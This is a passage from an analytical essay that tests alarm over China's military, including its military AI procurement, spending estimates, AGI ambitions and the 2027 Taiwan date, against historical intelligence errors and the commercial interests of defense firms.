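Intelligence agencies have also seriously underestimated threats. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one on August 29, 1949. On September 20, three days before President Truman announced the test, a CIA office was still giving the 1953 date.

Keith Brewer of naval intelligence went on doubting for years that the Soviets had the bomb, according to Kaplan. Brewer had worked at an American nuclear laboratory during the war and did not believe that another country could do the same. Ten years later, the same habit of doubting Soviet abilities led naval intelligence to low missile estimates that were nearly right, but other agencies ignored them, partly because the Navy had been badly wrong about the bomb.

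The Soviets did eventually build a large missile force, as Penkovskiy had warned they would even while he described their current one as a bluff. By October 1972 they had 1,527 ICBM launchers, against 1,054 on the American side. In 1974 Wohlstetter reviewed the Pentagon's forecasts from the 1960s and found that most had been too low. The analysts may have overcorrected after the missile gap. The false alarm of 1957 may also have contributed to the Soviet buildup by prompting an American one, to which the Soviets then responded. Political scientists call this pattern the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe and arm in turn.

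American officials have underestimated China too. In July 2009 the defense secretary, Robert Gates, said that China was projected to have no fifth-generation fighters, the most advanced type, by 2020. China's J-20 first flew in January 2011, while Gates was visiting Beijing, and entered service in 2017. Gates had used the projection to argue for ending production of the F-22, an expensive American fighter, which shows that low estimates can also help someone win a budget fight.

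The error about nuclear weapons was larger. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads and expected the number to at least double in ten years. Two years later it estimated more than 400. It now expects over 1,000 by 2030.

These cases can't show how often such alarms are false, because historians remember them for how wrong the forecasts were. They do show that a simple correction, such as halving every official estimate, would not work, since it would have improved the forecasts of 1960 but made those of 2020 worse.

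### Where the comparison with China holds and where it fails

China's forces are far easier to see than the Soviet Union's were. In 1960 the American intelligence agencies together could not rule out 200 Soviet launchers that didn't exist. In 2021 researchers outside government used commercial satellite images to find about 300 new missile silos in China's deserts and northern plains. Anyone who subscribes to such images can now count Chinese warships in port, so a company that claimed China had a fleet it doesn't have would soon be caught.

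There is also little doubt about China's industrial strength. China manufactures more than the United States does and builds more than half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. The Soviet economy, by contrast, was perhaps half the size of the American one, and analysts had to guess what its closed factories were making. Better evidence eventually showed that the United States had been ahead during the supposed missile gap, but it is very unlikely to show the same about shipbuilding today.

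The military problem is also different. Americans in 1960 feared a nuclear attack on their own country, which would have required hundreds of missiles. The main fear now is an attack on Taiwan, where, as Luckey pointed out, China can concentrate its forces.

The comparison holds better for claims about what China could produce. Air Force analysts estimated 500 bombers by assuming that the Soviets would use all the factory space they had. Brose's figure for Chinese shipbuilding capacity likewise includes the yards that make tankers and container ships. The figure is good evidence of how quickly China could replace its losses in a long war, but it does not show how large a navy China has decided to build.

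The lesson of the missile gap applies best to things that satellites cannot see. A picture of a drone does not show how well its software works, and no camera can record a decision like the one Soviet leaders made in 1958, to test a missile and then build hardly any. Claims about Chinese military AI and about when Xi Jinping might use force depend on evidence that satellites cannot provide, so they leave more room for exaggeration than claims about ships and missiles.

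## How far China's military AI has come

The PLA plans to build AI into its weapons, command and logistics, a process it calls "intelligentization". Xi Jinping treats it as a step toward a world-class military by mid-century. Outsiders judge the plan from what the PLA tries to buy, what its officers publish, what it puts on display and what American officials conclude from secret intelligence. None of this shows directly how Chinese AI would perform in a war over Taiwan.

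### What the PLA asks for and who gets the work

The PLA posts many of its requests to suppliers online, partly to reach companies it has not worked with before. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to pick out submarines in sonar recordings, track satellites or combine images from several sensors to find ships. Another was for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet.

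The total can be misleading because the researchers counted anything that might involve AI, including data collection and hardware that AI systems could run on. The requests include license-plate readers for military base gates and a tool for finding out whether a phone's owner has been gambling, as well as the targeting software. The researchers found no request for a major weapons system. Most requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out ideas and expected some to fail.

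A military's requests are good evidence of what it wants, and often of what it lacks. The PLA repeatedly asked for help finding submarines because American submarines are harder to detect than its own. These requests are as much evidence that China is behind as that it is catching up, though a company selling undersea drones could cite them as proof of the latter.

The study covers only unclassified requests, so it may miss the PLA's most advanced work. The requests have since gone offline, and the researchers do not cite individual ones because the material is sensitive, so other people can't easily check their interpretation.

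Contract awards are slightly stronger evidence than requests, because they show that the PLA chose a supplier. In 2025 CSET, the Georgetown University research center where Probasco and colleagues work, published a study of 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. The contracts went to 1,560 organizations, 338 of which won at least twice. Nearly three-quarters of those 338 were firms that declared no state ownership. Two-thirds of these firms were founded after 2010, so China evidently has defense startups too.

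But the old suppliers still lead. Eleven of the fifteen organizations with the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutes with defense ties. The roughly 250 firms without declared state ownership won 764 contracts, an average of about three each. These figures don't measure the value of the contracts, so a small software job counts the same as a large one.

The PLA keeps some newcomers out, too. Many of its requests are open only to bidders with at least three years of experience, a rule that would have barred Anduril until 2020. But it makes exceptions, since it has asked for models from DeepSeek, an AI company founded in 2023. An award also doesn't prove that the best bidder won. In July 2023 the PLA's equipment department publicly asked for tips about corrupt purchasing since October 2017, including cases of officials helping companies win bids.

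### What Chinese officers write about AI

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), reviews more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in journals linked to the PLA. Most articles are about the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to checking whether a strike destroyed it. The writers hope that AI will combine information from different services, coordinate groups of uncrewed vehicles and shorten the time between spotting a target and firing at it.

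Logistics gets less attention abroad but more detailed coverage in the Chinese media. Army, navy and air force units have all reported using AI to manage warehouses. This could matter in a war, because moving fuel and ammunition quickly is one of the harder parts of an invasion. Chinese companies also already do this kind of work well.

Articles in military journals show what officers and their researchers consider worth pursuing, but they are poor evidence of what units do, as the RAND researchers acknowledge. Xi has made intelligentization a priority, so an officer who hopes for promotion has a reason to write about its promise. The articles' complaints are better evidence, because an author gains less by reporting trouble with it. Still, a researcher who wants a grant also has a reason to describe a problem.

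The most common complaint is a shortage of data. An AI system needs many real examples to learn to recognize a submarine or predict an enemy pilot's next turn, and the PLA has few. Sensors work badly underwater, and Chinese pilots have not fought an air battle in decades. Researchers propose collecting more data in exercises and filling the gaps with simulated examples. Simulation helps, but a simulated American submarine behaves as its programmers expect, which may not match how a real one behaves.

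The writers also worry about the people who will use the software. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for what many of its officers struggle to do: judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make an operational decision, deploy forces and cope with surprises. Chinese planners hope that AI systems that recommend decisions will make up for these weaknesses. But an officer who can't judge a situation will struggle to notice when a recommendation is wrong. One writer, from an army college in Nanjing, argues that users must know how to question an AI system and understand its limits, which takes training that many officers haven't had.

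Probasco and colleagues warn that weak Chinese AI could also be dangerous, because commanders who rely on it too heavily could misread a crisis and escalate it. Wang and colleagues found that the Chinese articles paid little attention to this danger.

### Parades, swarms and DeepSeek

On September 3, 2025, the PLA held a parade in Beijing for the 80th anniversary of the end of the Second World War. It displayed hypersonic anti-ship missiles, pilotless aircraft, large undersea drones and four-legged robots. The display is evidence that China has built at least a few of each, or convincing models, and wants foreigners to know. But observers cannot tell from a parade how many more exist or whether they work, which is how the Moscow air show of 1955 misled American analysts.

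Tests reveal more than parades do, but they usually take place under easy conditions. In 2017 CETC, a state-owned electronics company and one of the biggest contract winners in CSET's study, flew a swarm of 119 small drones, beating the Pentagon's 103 from the year before. The flight showed that software could keep that many aircraft in formation without a collision. But nobody was jamming the drones' radios, and the drones did not have to find a moving ship. At least six years later, the PLA was still asking suppliers for a way to control 80 aircraft at long range.

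DeepSeek's models have drawn particular attention because they rival good American ones and anyone can download them. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the PLA was increasingly requesting them in tenders, and that the state arms maker Norinco had unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could carry out support missions by itself. Researchers at a technical university in Xi'an said their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. Those figures measure the system's speed, not the quality of its assessments.

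Official American reports draw on intelligence that academics never see, but they usually give conclusions without the evidence behind them. The Pentagon also writes its report on China while asking Congress for money. Its December 2025 report called the Chinese buildup "historic" (Noury, 2025, *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*). The Pentagon thinks the PLA is preparing to offer Xi credible options for a "decisive victory" over Taiwan by 2027 (Noude, 2026, *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements*). In March 2026, US intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders did not then plan to invade in 2027. Both assessments can be right, because the Pentagon was describing what China wants to be able to do and the agencies what it intends to do.

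### From a request to a working weapon

Suppose the PLA asks for software that finds submarines in sonar data. A company wins the contract and delivers a program that does well on recordings from a quiet stretch of sea. The navy must then install it on ships with different sensors, train crews to use it, and connect it to the aircraft that would attack the submarine. Meanwhile, the enemy will change how its submarines sound and move. The project can fail at any of these stages, and the public usually sees only the request and perhaps the contract award.

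American programs fail at the same stages. Replicator fell short of its target, and the Altius drone had trouble in Ukraine. Counting a Chinese tender as a finished weapon, while counting American weapons only once they have been shown to work, overstates China's progress relative to America's.

The US military has used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help choose targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. No Chinese targeting system has a similar public record, mainly because China has not been at war. The lack of a record doesn't prove that Chinese systems are bad, but it means that any confident claim about how good they are, from Palantir or anyone else, goes beyond the public evidence.

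### Inexperience, purges and corruption

The fullest recent account of the PLA's weaknesses is *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The title refers to what happens to an army that has not fought for a long time. *Peace Disease* draws on interviews with military personnel from countries including Japan, India, Taiwan and the United States, some of whom had encountered Chinese forces at sea or in the air. It first calls China a formidable military challenge, then describes what might go wrong for it in a war.

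China has not fought a major war since its border conflict with Vietnam in 1979, in which it did poorly. China's air force last shot down a crewed aircraft in 1967 (Ma, 2026, *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*). Exercises are supposed to make up for this lack of combat experience, but CSIS found that they are often scripted or too easy, and Chinese studies mockingly describe the air force's pilot training as "nanny-style". Observers say that Chinese pilots are much better at hitting fixed targets than moving ones.

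The purges have added to these problems. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled He Weidong, one of the two vice chairmen of the commission that runs the armed forces. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced an investigation of the other, Zhang Youxia, one of the few senior officers who had fought against Vietnam. Jones and colleagues think Xi may be choosing loyal replacements over capable ones. Each unit also has a political commissar who shares authority with its commander, which could slow decisions in battle. The purges could eventually leave the PLA with more honest officers, but for now the remaining officers have good reason to wait for orders.

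CSIS does not spell out what these weaknesses mean for AI, but several would affect it directly. An AI system trained on data from scripted exercises will learn the script. CSIS also warns of falsified maintenance books and training certificates. The PLA wants AI to predict when equipment will break down, but AI can't do that from falsified records. CSIS also lists finding and striking unplanned targets among the PLA's main weaknesses, and this is the task Chinese researchers most want AI to speed up.

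Jones and colleagues looked for weaknesses because they think other studies dwell on strengths, so their list is not a balanced estimate of the whole force. They add that any military, including the American one, would face serious trouble in a war with a major power. American forces have spent decades fighting insurgents and smaller states. Combat experience does not reliably predict performance. Russia had been fighting in Syria for more than six years when it failed to take Kyiv in 2022.

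A lower opinion of the PLA does not necessarily lead to fewer recommended military purchases. CSIS recommends that the United States exploit China's weakness undersea by building relatively cheap underwater drones faster. Anduril makes underwater drones, so it could use this report to sell them as easily as one that described the PLA as unbeatable.

### Where China leads and where it trails

| Field | China's position | Evidence |
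|---|---|---|
| Number of warships | Ahead | More than 400 ships, about a third more than the US Navy, though American ships are larger on average |
| Small drones | Ahead in production | Chinese companies dominate the world market |
| Facial recognition | Among the leaders | CSET's assessment; most useful for policing and guarding bases |
| Language models | Close behind | CSET considers them competitive but behind the best American models |
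| Advanced AI chips | Behind | The PLA asks suppliers for Nvidia and AMD chips |
| Submarine warfare | Behind | CSIS calls it an "Achilles' heel", though the navy is working on it |
| Hitting moving targets | Probably behind | Interviews with people who have observed Chinese forces |
| AI for command and targeting | Unknown | Thousands of requests, but no record of use in war |

China does best where the military can draw on a huge civilian industry, as it does with ships and small drones, and worse where success depends on combat experience or imported parts. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate that smugglers had taken some computers with the company's chips into China. The smuggling suggests that buyers could not get comparable chips in China.

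Sankar's objection to the term "near-peer" therefore holds for only some of these fields. The startups' products matter most for the last field, where there is the least evidence.

### Does China outspend the Pentagon on weapons?

Spending should be easier to measure than software. In December 2026, CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* was the first to describe an estimate by the Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington defense consultancy, that China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. The Jerusalem Post's *China overtakes US in spending on defense procurement* quotes the consultancy's warning that American forces will soon face an opponent "better armed in both quantitative and qualitative terms".

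The consultancy has done paid research for the Pentagon, though it does not sell drones, and its founder, Jackie Deal, has a very negative view of Beijing. The estimate appeared while Congress was debating the $1.5 trillion defense budget. President Trump, who was urging lawmakers to pass it, claimed that China spends "over 4 Trillion Dollars" on its military. That is more than eight times the highest figure in the table below and about a fifth of China's annual economic output.

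China publishes a total budget but few details, and in yuan. Anyone who wants dollars must choose how to convert them, and the choice can change the answer by a factor of two. Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024), in *Estimating China’s Defense Spending*, explain the options with World Bank price surveys. Suppose the PLA paid 6.8 billion yuan for a batch of missiles in 2017:

- At the market exchange rate of 6.8 yuan to the dollar, the missiles cost $1 billion.
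- Many goods and services are cheaper in China, so a dollar's worth of them cost only 4.2 yuan on average. At this rate, known as purchasing power parity, the missiles cost $1.6 billion.
- Machinery and equipment were more expensive in China, at 9.3 yuan for what a dollar would buy in the United States. At this rate the missiles cost about $730 million.

Fravel and colleagues argue that high estimates of Chinese spending often use the second rate for everything. That rate suits food and haircuts but not jet engines, for which China has had to import parts or pay to develop its own. Their objection is weaker for ships. The World Bank's survey covers civilian machinery, and Chinese shipyards build more cheaply than American ones, so the third rate probably understates the value of China's spending on its navy.

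Accounts of the consultancy's method differ. Noude reports that other researchers object to its use of purchasing power parity. According to *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026), Deal replies that the study estimated what the United States would have to pay for comparable weapons and did not convert Chinese spending. Most accounts of the dispute also quote Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, who called threat inflation "a major problem" in judging Chinese forces. But Swaine wrote that in June 2022, more than four years before the estimate appeared, so he was not criticizing this study.

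If Deal's description is right, the method's advantage is that pricing weapons in dollars gives a rough measure of what China got for its money. A destroyer is just as dangerous if its builders earned low wages. But the result depends on American prices, so if an American shipyard doubles what it charges, the estimate of China's spending goes up even if China builds no more ships. The CIA valued Soviet forces in a similar way during the Cold War, and the economist Franklyn Holzman pointed out that a pay rise for American soldiers made the Soviet Union appear to spend more. The method also assumes that each Chinese weapon is as good as the American one used to price it.

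Sankar and Luckey say the Pentagon pays far too much for its weapons. If they are right, part of the $158 billion reflects American waste, and the estimate is better evidence for their complaint about procurement than for a claim about Chinese spending.

China's own figures offer a rough check. In 2017, the last year for which China published a breakdown, equipment, including research and repairs, took about 41 percent of the official budget. The same share of the 2024 budget would be about $95 billion at the market exchange rate. *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, from the ChinaPower Project at CSIS, reports that the Pentagon puts real spending 32 to 63 percent above the official budget. At the top of that range, 41 percent would be about $155 billion.

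The consultancy's figure is therefore possible, but close to the top of the range. Much of the spending outside the official budget goes to paramilitary police and pensions, which would lower the equipment figure. The Heritage Foundation's *China Isn’t Just Spending More, It’s Spending Smarter* argues that equipment spending has grown much faster than the rest of the budget, which would raise it.

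| Estimate | Year | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official budgets | 2024 | Defense budgets, at the market rate | $232 billion | $825 billion |
| SIPRI | 2025 | All military spending, at the market rate | $336 billion | $954 billion |
| Fravel and colleagues | 2024 | Also veterans, coast guards and similar items, adjusted for prices | $471 billion | About $1.3 trillion |
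| Long Term Strategy Group | 2024 | Equipment only, at American prices | $158 billion | $152 billion |

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that the United States spends nearly three times as much on its military as China. SIPRI counts all military spending, while the consultancy counts only equipment, so the two estimates are compatible. The Pentagon spends most of its money on pay, operations and maintenance for forces stationed around the world. It also has a separate budget for research and development, which is nearly as large as its procurement budget.

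The comparison with SIPRI shows that a $6 billion lead means little, since it is only 4 percent of the total and far smaller than the uncertainty in the conversion. The consultancy put China's lead at $3 billion in 2022 and says it has grown since, so over three years it would add up to between $12 billion and $15 billion, roughly the price of one new American aircraft carrier. The United States had outbought China for decades before that, and many of those ships and aircraft are still in service. The study supports the claim that China now acquires about as much new hardware each year as the United States, if its weapons are as good. That is a serious finding, but the headline claim that China outspends the Pentagon is not reliable.

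Inflated comparisons of Chinese and American military spending often count different things for the two countries. Fravel and colleagues criticize a 2020 Heritage Foundation study that left military research out of the American total but included it in the Chinese one. They also point out that if China spent $700 billion a year, as one senator claimed in 2023, it should have more submarines, carriers and modern aircraft than it does.

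### Does China spend three times as much on AI?

Alexandr Wang has said that China spends three times as much on AI as the United States. In his 2025 letter to Trump, he put the ratio at ten to one, but for government spending on adopting AI. Whether either ratio is right depends on whose spending he includes.

The best-known estimate of Chinese military spending on AI comes from a 2020 CSET study, which found that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. The Pentagon requested a similar amount, $1.8 billion, for AI in its 2024 budget. But China's military budget is much smaller, so AI takes up about 0.7 percent of it, compared with about 0.2 percent of the American one. Wang's three-to-one ratio is therefore about right when measured as a share of the budget.

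The Chinese estimate is old, and the PLA has probably increased its spending since. The American figure depends heavily on what is counted as AI spending. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, many of which use AI, about eight times the Chinese estimate.

Wang's claim looks stronger if Chinese state investment in companies is counted. Stanford researchers estimate that Chinese government funds invested about $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023, or almost $8 billion a year, more than four times the Pentagon's $1.8 billion AI budget. But the Chinese figure covers investment across a whole economy, while the Pentagon's covers one department. In the United States, most investment in AI companies comes from private investors. Stanford's AI Index counted $109 billion of private investment in American AI in 2024 and about $9 billion in China.

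Wang could defend a three-to-one ratio by comparing shares of military budgets or state investment, and a critic could reverse it by counting private money. Scale AI sells to the American government, so Wang has a reason to compare government spending and leave out private investment. None of these ratios would help an official much in deciding whether to buy more from Scale, because they measure spending, not whether each country's soldiers have AI that works.

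## Whether China is racing, and whether 2027 is a deadline

Companies that warn of a race with China rarely explain what the race is for. The word "race" covers at least three contests. In one, companies or governments compete to build AGI first. In another, armed forces compete to use AI in targeting, logistics and command. The oldest is the contest to produce more ships, missiles and drones than the other side.

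Each contest requires different evidence. Ships can be counted in satellite images. Investment, computing power and official plans indicate whether a country is trying to build AGI. Military AI has to be tested in exercises and wars, and the PLA's record there is too limited to judge.

China is clearly competing in weapons. In its annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (Department of War, 2025), the Pentagon writes that the PLA measures itself against the United States, its "strong enemy". China's announced defense budget has nearly doubled since Xi Jinping's first full year as party leader. China is also competing in military AI, since intelligentization is official policy. The serious dispute is over whether it is racing to build AGI.

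### AGI in Beijing's plans

China's most comprehensive national plan for AI is the AI+ Initiative, published by the government in August 2025. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in it. Like the 2015 Internet+ program, the initiative aims to spread a technology through one industry after another, in this case to help the economy and cope with an aging population. Its own target for 2027 is for AI agents and smart devices to pass 70 percent adoption. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does mention general AI, but commits the country only to "explore development paths" toward it.

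Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time. Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-author adds that the government has made no concerted effort to centralize the country's computing power, which a state AGI project would need. In the United States, by contrast, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI.

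But a public economic plan is unlikely to reveal a secret program. No published American plan mentioned the original Manhattan Project. *Triple Risk* allows for this by saying that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public". It also cites an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. The lack of centralized computing is better evidence than the wording of a plan, because a giant data center is hard to hide from satellites, although they can't show what the chips inside are doing.

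Chinese companies are more open about their ambitions. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. These executives need to attract investors and engineers, so their statements deserve the same caution as Alexandr Wang's.

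Transformer plays down these ambitions by comparing budgets. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But Zhipu is small, so choosing it favors Transformer's argument. Alibaba promised in 2025 to spend more than $50 billion on cloud computing and AI over three years. That is well below what the largest American companies spend, but it is enough to take China's ambitions seriously.

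Chinese researchers also disagree about what AGI is and how to reach it. The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less like a finish line. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, think AGI must be able to act in the physical world. An observer who looked only for huge data centers could therefore miss some of China's work on AGI.

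### Close in models, short of chips

Chinese language models are competitive, though CSET considers them behind the best American ones. This shows that Chinese companies are good at building models, but not that they are trying to reach AGI first, because a follower can save time and money by learning from the leader's published methods and its models' answers.

China has less computing power than the United States. Transformer reports that American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new data centers, and that Chinese laboratories have neither the money nor the advanced chips to match them.

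China may be short of computing power because it isn't seeking AGI, or because it can't get enough advanced chips, which Washington has restricted since 2022. It is hard to tell which from outside. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry, plenty of data and few advanced chips. If the chip shortage helped shape that policy, China could change the policy when it has more chips.

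China seems to be putting self-sufficiency in chips ahead of speed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can get with a license, because China is trying to build its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes his view that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". A government racing to build AGI would probably take every chip it could get. Putting self-sufficiency first makes more sense in a long competition than in one that ends when somebody wins. But Bessent was defending his own government's chip policy, and smugglers have evidently found Chinese customers for better chips.

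### Using one race to argue for another

Some people think the race to AGI will decide the other two. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls this the dominance doctrine and sets out its steps. First, AI becomes good enough to do AI research, so the leader's AI improves faster and faster and rivals can never catch up. The leader then uses its AI to design new weapons, such as missile defenses that could stop a nuclear attack, or vast coordinated swarms of drones. Finally, it can disarm every rival with little damage to itself. If this is right, a country that falls even slightly behind could end up disarmed.

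Every step of the doctrine is open to dispute. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, and other scholars who expect spies to erase any lead quickly. The doctrine is also an odd reason to buy drones. If it is correct, the government should spend its money on computing power and on guarding AI laboratories rather than on today's drones, which would be obsolete once a superintelligence could design far better weapons.

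Defense startups nevertheless invoke the doctrine's urgency. Karp has said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will, and that "we have to dominate". But Palantir's military customers are buying software to analyze data and choose targets, and they need it to work whether or not anyone builds AGI. Wang has invoked both the contest to build better AI models and the contest to use AI in war. Transformer quotes him telling a House subcommittee that the country that integrates new technology into war-fighting fastest and most effectively "wins". His 2025 letter to Trump relied partly on the quality of China's commercial models, but access to good commercial models doesn't ensure that an army can do military tasks such as finding submarines.

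Critics would also be wrong to treat China's apparent lack of interest in AGI as a reason to relax about its military. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that Chinese developers are racing toward "efficiency, adoption, and physical integration". Progress in these areas would help a country build cheap drones and run supply depots. The AI+ Initiative therefore weakens Wang's case for an "AI war" but slightly strengthens Brose's warning about mass-produced autonomous weapons.

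### How 2027 became a deadline

The PLA dates its founding to August 1, 1927. In October 2020 Communist Party leaders set a "centenary goal" for 2027, adding to the existing milestones of 2035 and mid-century. They did not say publicly exactly what the PLA had to achieve by then.

The 2027 date became famous in the United States through Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific. In March 2021 he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the threat to Taiwan was manifest "in the next six years". People in Washington began to talk of the "Davidson Window", a phrase Fox News was still explaining to readers in 2026. Davidson had a budget to defend, since his command was asking Congress for about $27 billion for the Pacific over six years. In June 2021 General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, told Congress that Xi had set a goal for the PLA's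 capabilities. Milley saw no sign that China intended to attack in the next year or two.

In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi had told the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. He added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in that year or any other, but many people remembered only the date.

Some people in the defense business turned 2027 into a deadline. A team at Anduril, for example, had the slogan "China 27". Sankar's warning that Xi wants the PLA ready before the end of the decade is closer to what Burns said.

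The year 2027 also matters to investors in AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and soon afterwards launched a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centers. His date comes from a forecast of technical progress and is unrelated to the PLA's, which marks an anniversary. But someone who hears both can easily conclude that one great crisis is due in 2027.

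Anduril's own plans fit poorly with its slogan. Drone wingmen are not due before 2029, and Luckey's most interesting ideas are about ten years away. These plans make sense only if the company expects the danger from China to last well beyond 2027.

### Being ready for a war and planning one

The Pentagon lists three goals that the PLA must meet by 2027: to be able to win a "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan, to offset American power in nuclear weapons and other strategic fields, and to deter and control other countries in the region. It sums these up by saying that by the end of 2027 China "expects to be able to fight and win a war on Taiwan". This describes what Chinese leaders expect of their own forces, and is not a prediction that they will attack or even that they would win.

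In their yearly survey of threats, published on March 18, 2026, the US intelligence agencies wrote that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027, "nor do they have a fixed timeline for achieving unification". Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Intelligence* that, according to the agencies, Chinese officials also think an amphibious invasion would carry "a high risk of failure". The agencies' judgment is consistent with what Burns actually said, but Liang points out that it contradicts the common interpretation of his remark.

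A readiness target sets what forces generals must have by a certain date. An invasion requires a further decision by political leaders, and then preparations that are hard to hide, such as gathering ships, calling up reserves, and moving fuel and medical supplies to the coast. Armies routinely prepare for wars that their governments hope to avoid. But once the forces exist, leaders can change their minds much faster than a rival can build missiles. Military planners therefore focus closely on capability, and the intelligence agencies' finding does not settle how much the Pentagon should buy.

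The finding is also limited to current plans for an invasion. In the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (ODNI, 2026), the agencies say they are concerned mainly with threats over the next year, and the word "currently" allows for a change of plan. The Pentagon thinks China is also preparing other options, including missile strikes and possibly a blockade. Defense News' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) quotes the agencies' view that Beijing would prefer to take control without force "if possible".

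Official Chinese statements are mixed on that preference. The government's annual work report has included the phrase "peaceful unification" only once in five years, according to the Department of War. After Beijing left it out again in March 2025, China's Taiwan Affairs Office said that peaceful unification was still the basic policy. The department concludes that Beijing is trying to force Taiwan into unification through constant pressure and some inducements. If so, a serious crisis could come even if Beijing has no plan to invade.

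Governments can understate threats for political reasons, just as companies can exaggerate them. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) notes that the agencies did not explain their reasoning in the public version, and that Trump was taking a softer tone toward China and planning a summit in Beijing. These are reasons for caution about the assessment, but the softer tone evidently did not stop officials from describing the buildup. The Pentagon published its warning about 2027 under the same president, in a report whose preface praised relations with China.

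The two ways of reading 2027 lead to different purchases. If 2027 is the year of an invasion, the Pentagon should buy weapons that factories can deliver within months, mostly established missiles and simple drones. If it is the year from which China could choose to fight, the danger will last into the 2030s, and there is time to develop and properly test better drones. The startups' sales argument uses both readings, because the companies need the threat to be close enough to justify looser rules but long-lasting enough for their most ambitious products to matter.

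### The talks of 2026

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026. On the last day, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) observed that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. That night the White House announced more modest results: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear what kinds of incidents were meant and what notice each side would give.

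The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's own list of results, in People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), still uses the term AI. A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" here just means talks about AI, but readers could mistake the name for evidence that both governments are racing to build machines that surpass humans.

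Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that at the White House in September, Xi had urged that AI stay "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work.

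Xi's appeal for human control is consistent with a government that is not racing to AGI, but also with one that is behind, because limits on the most advanced AI would mostly hold back American companies. American behavior is just as hard to interpret. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, and Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead. Rivals can talk while they compete, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for much of the Cold War.

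The agreement would change little in the competition over military AI, even if both sides kept it. A targeting system that recommends a strike and waits for an officer's approval would satisfy it, and so would a swarm of drones launched on a general's orders. Neither China's September list nor Bessent's account of the November meeting includes a limit on how many ships, missiles or drones either country builds. The talks therefore do little to weaken Brose's case, which rests on Chinese production.

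The September promise most relevant to 2027 is the two militaries' agreement to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. This fits the intelligence agencies' view that China is not planning an invasion, but it is weak evidence, since a government preparing a surprise attack would also want to seem cooperative. The memorandum will be useful only if Chinese officers answer during a crisis. The Department of War notes that in late 2024 the PLA turned down a meeting with the US defense secretary and a call from the top American military officer.

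## Whether the firms created the alarm, and what it has earned them

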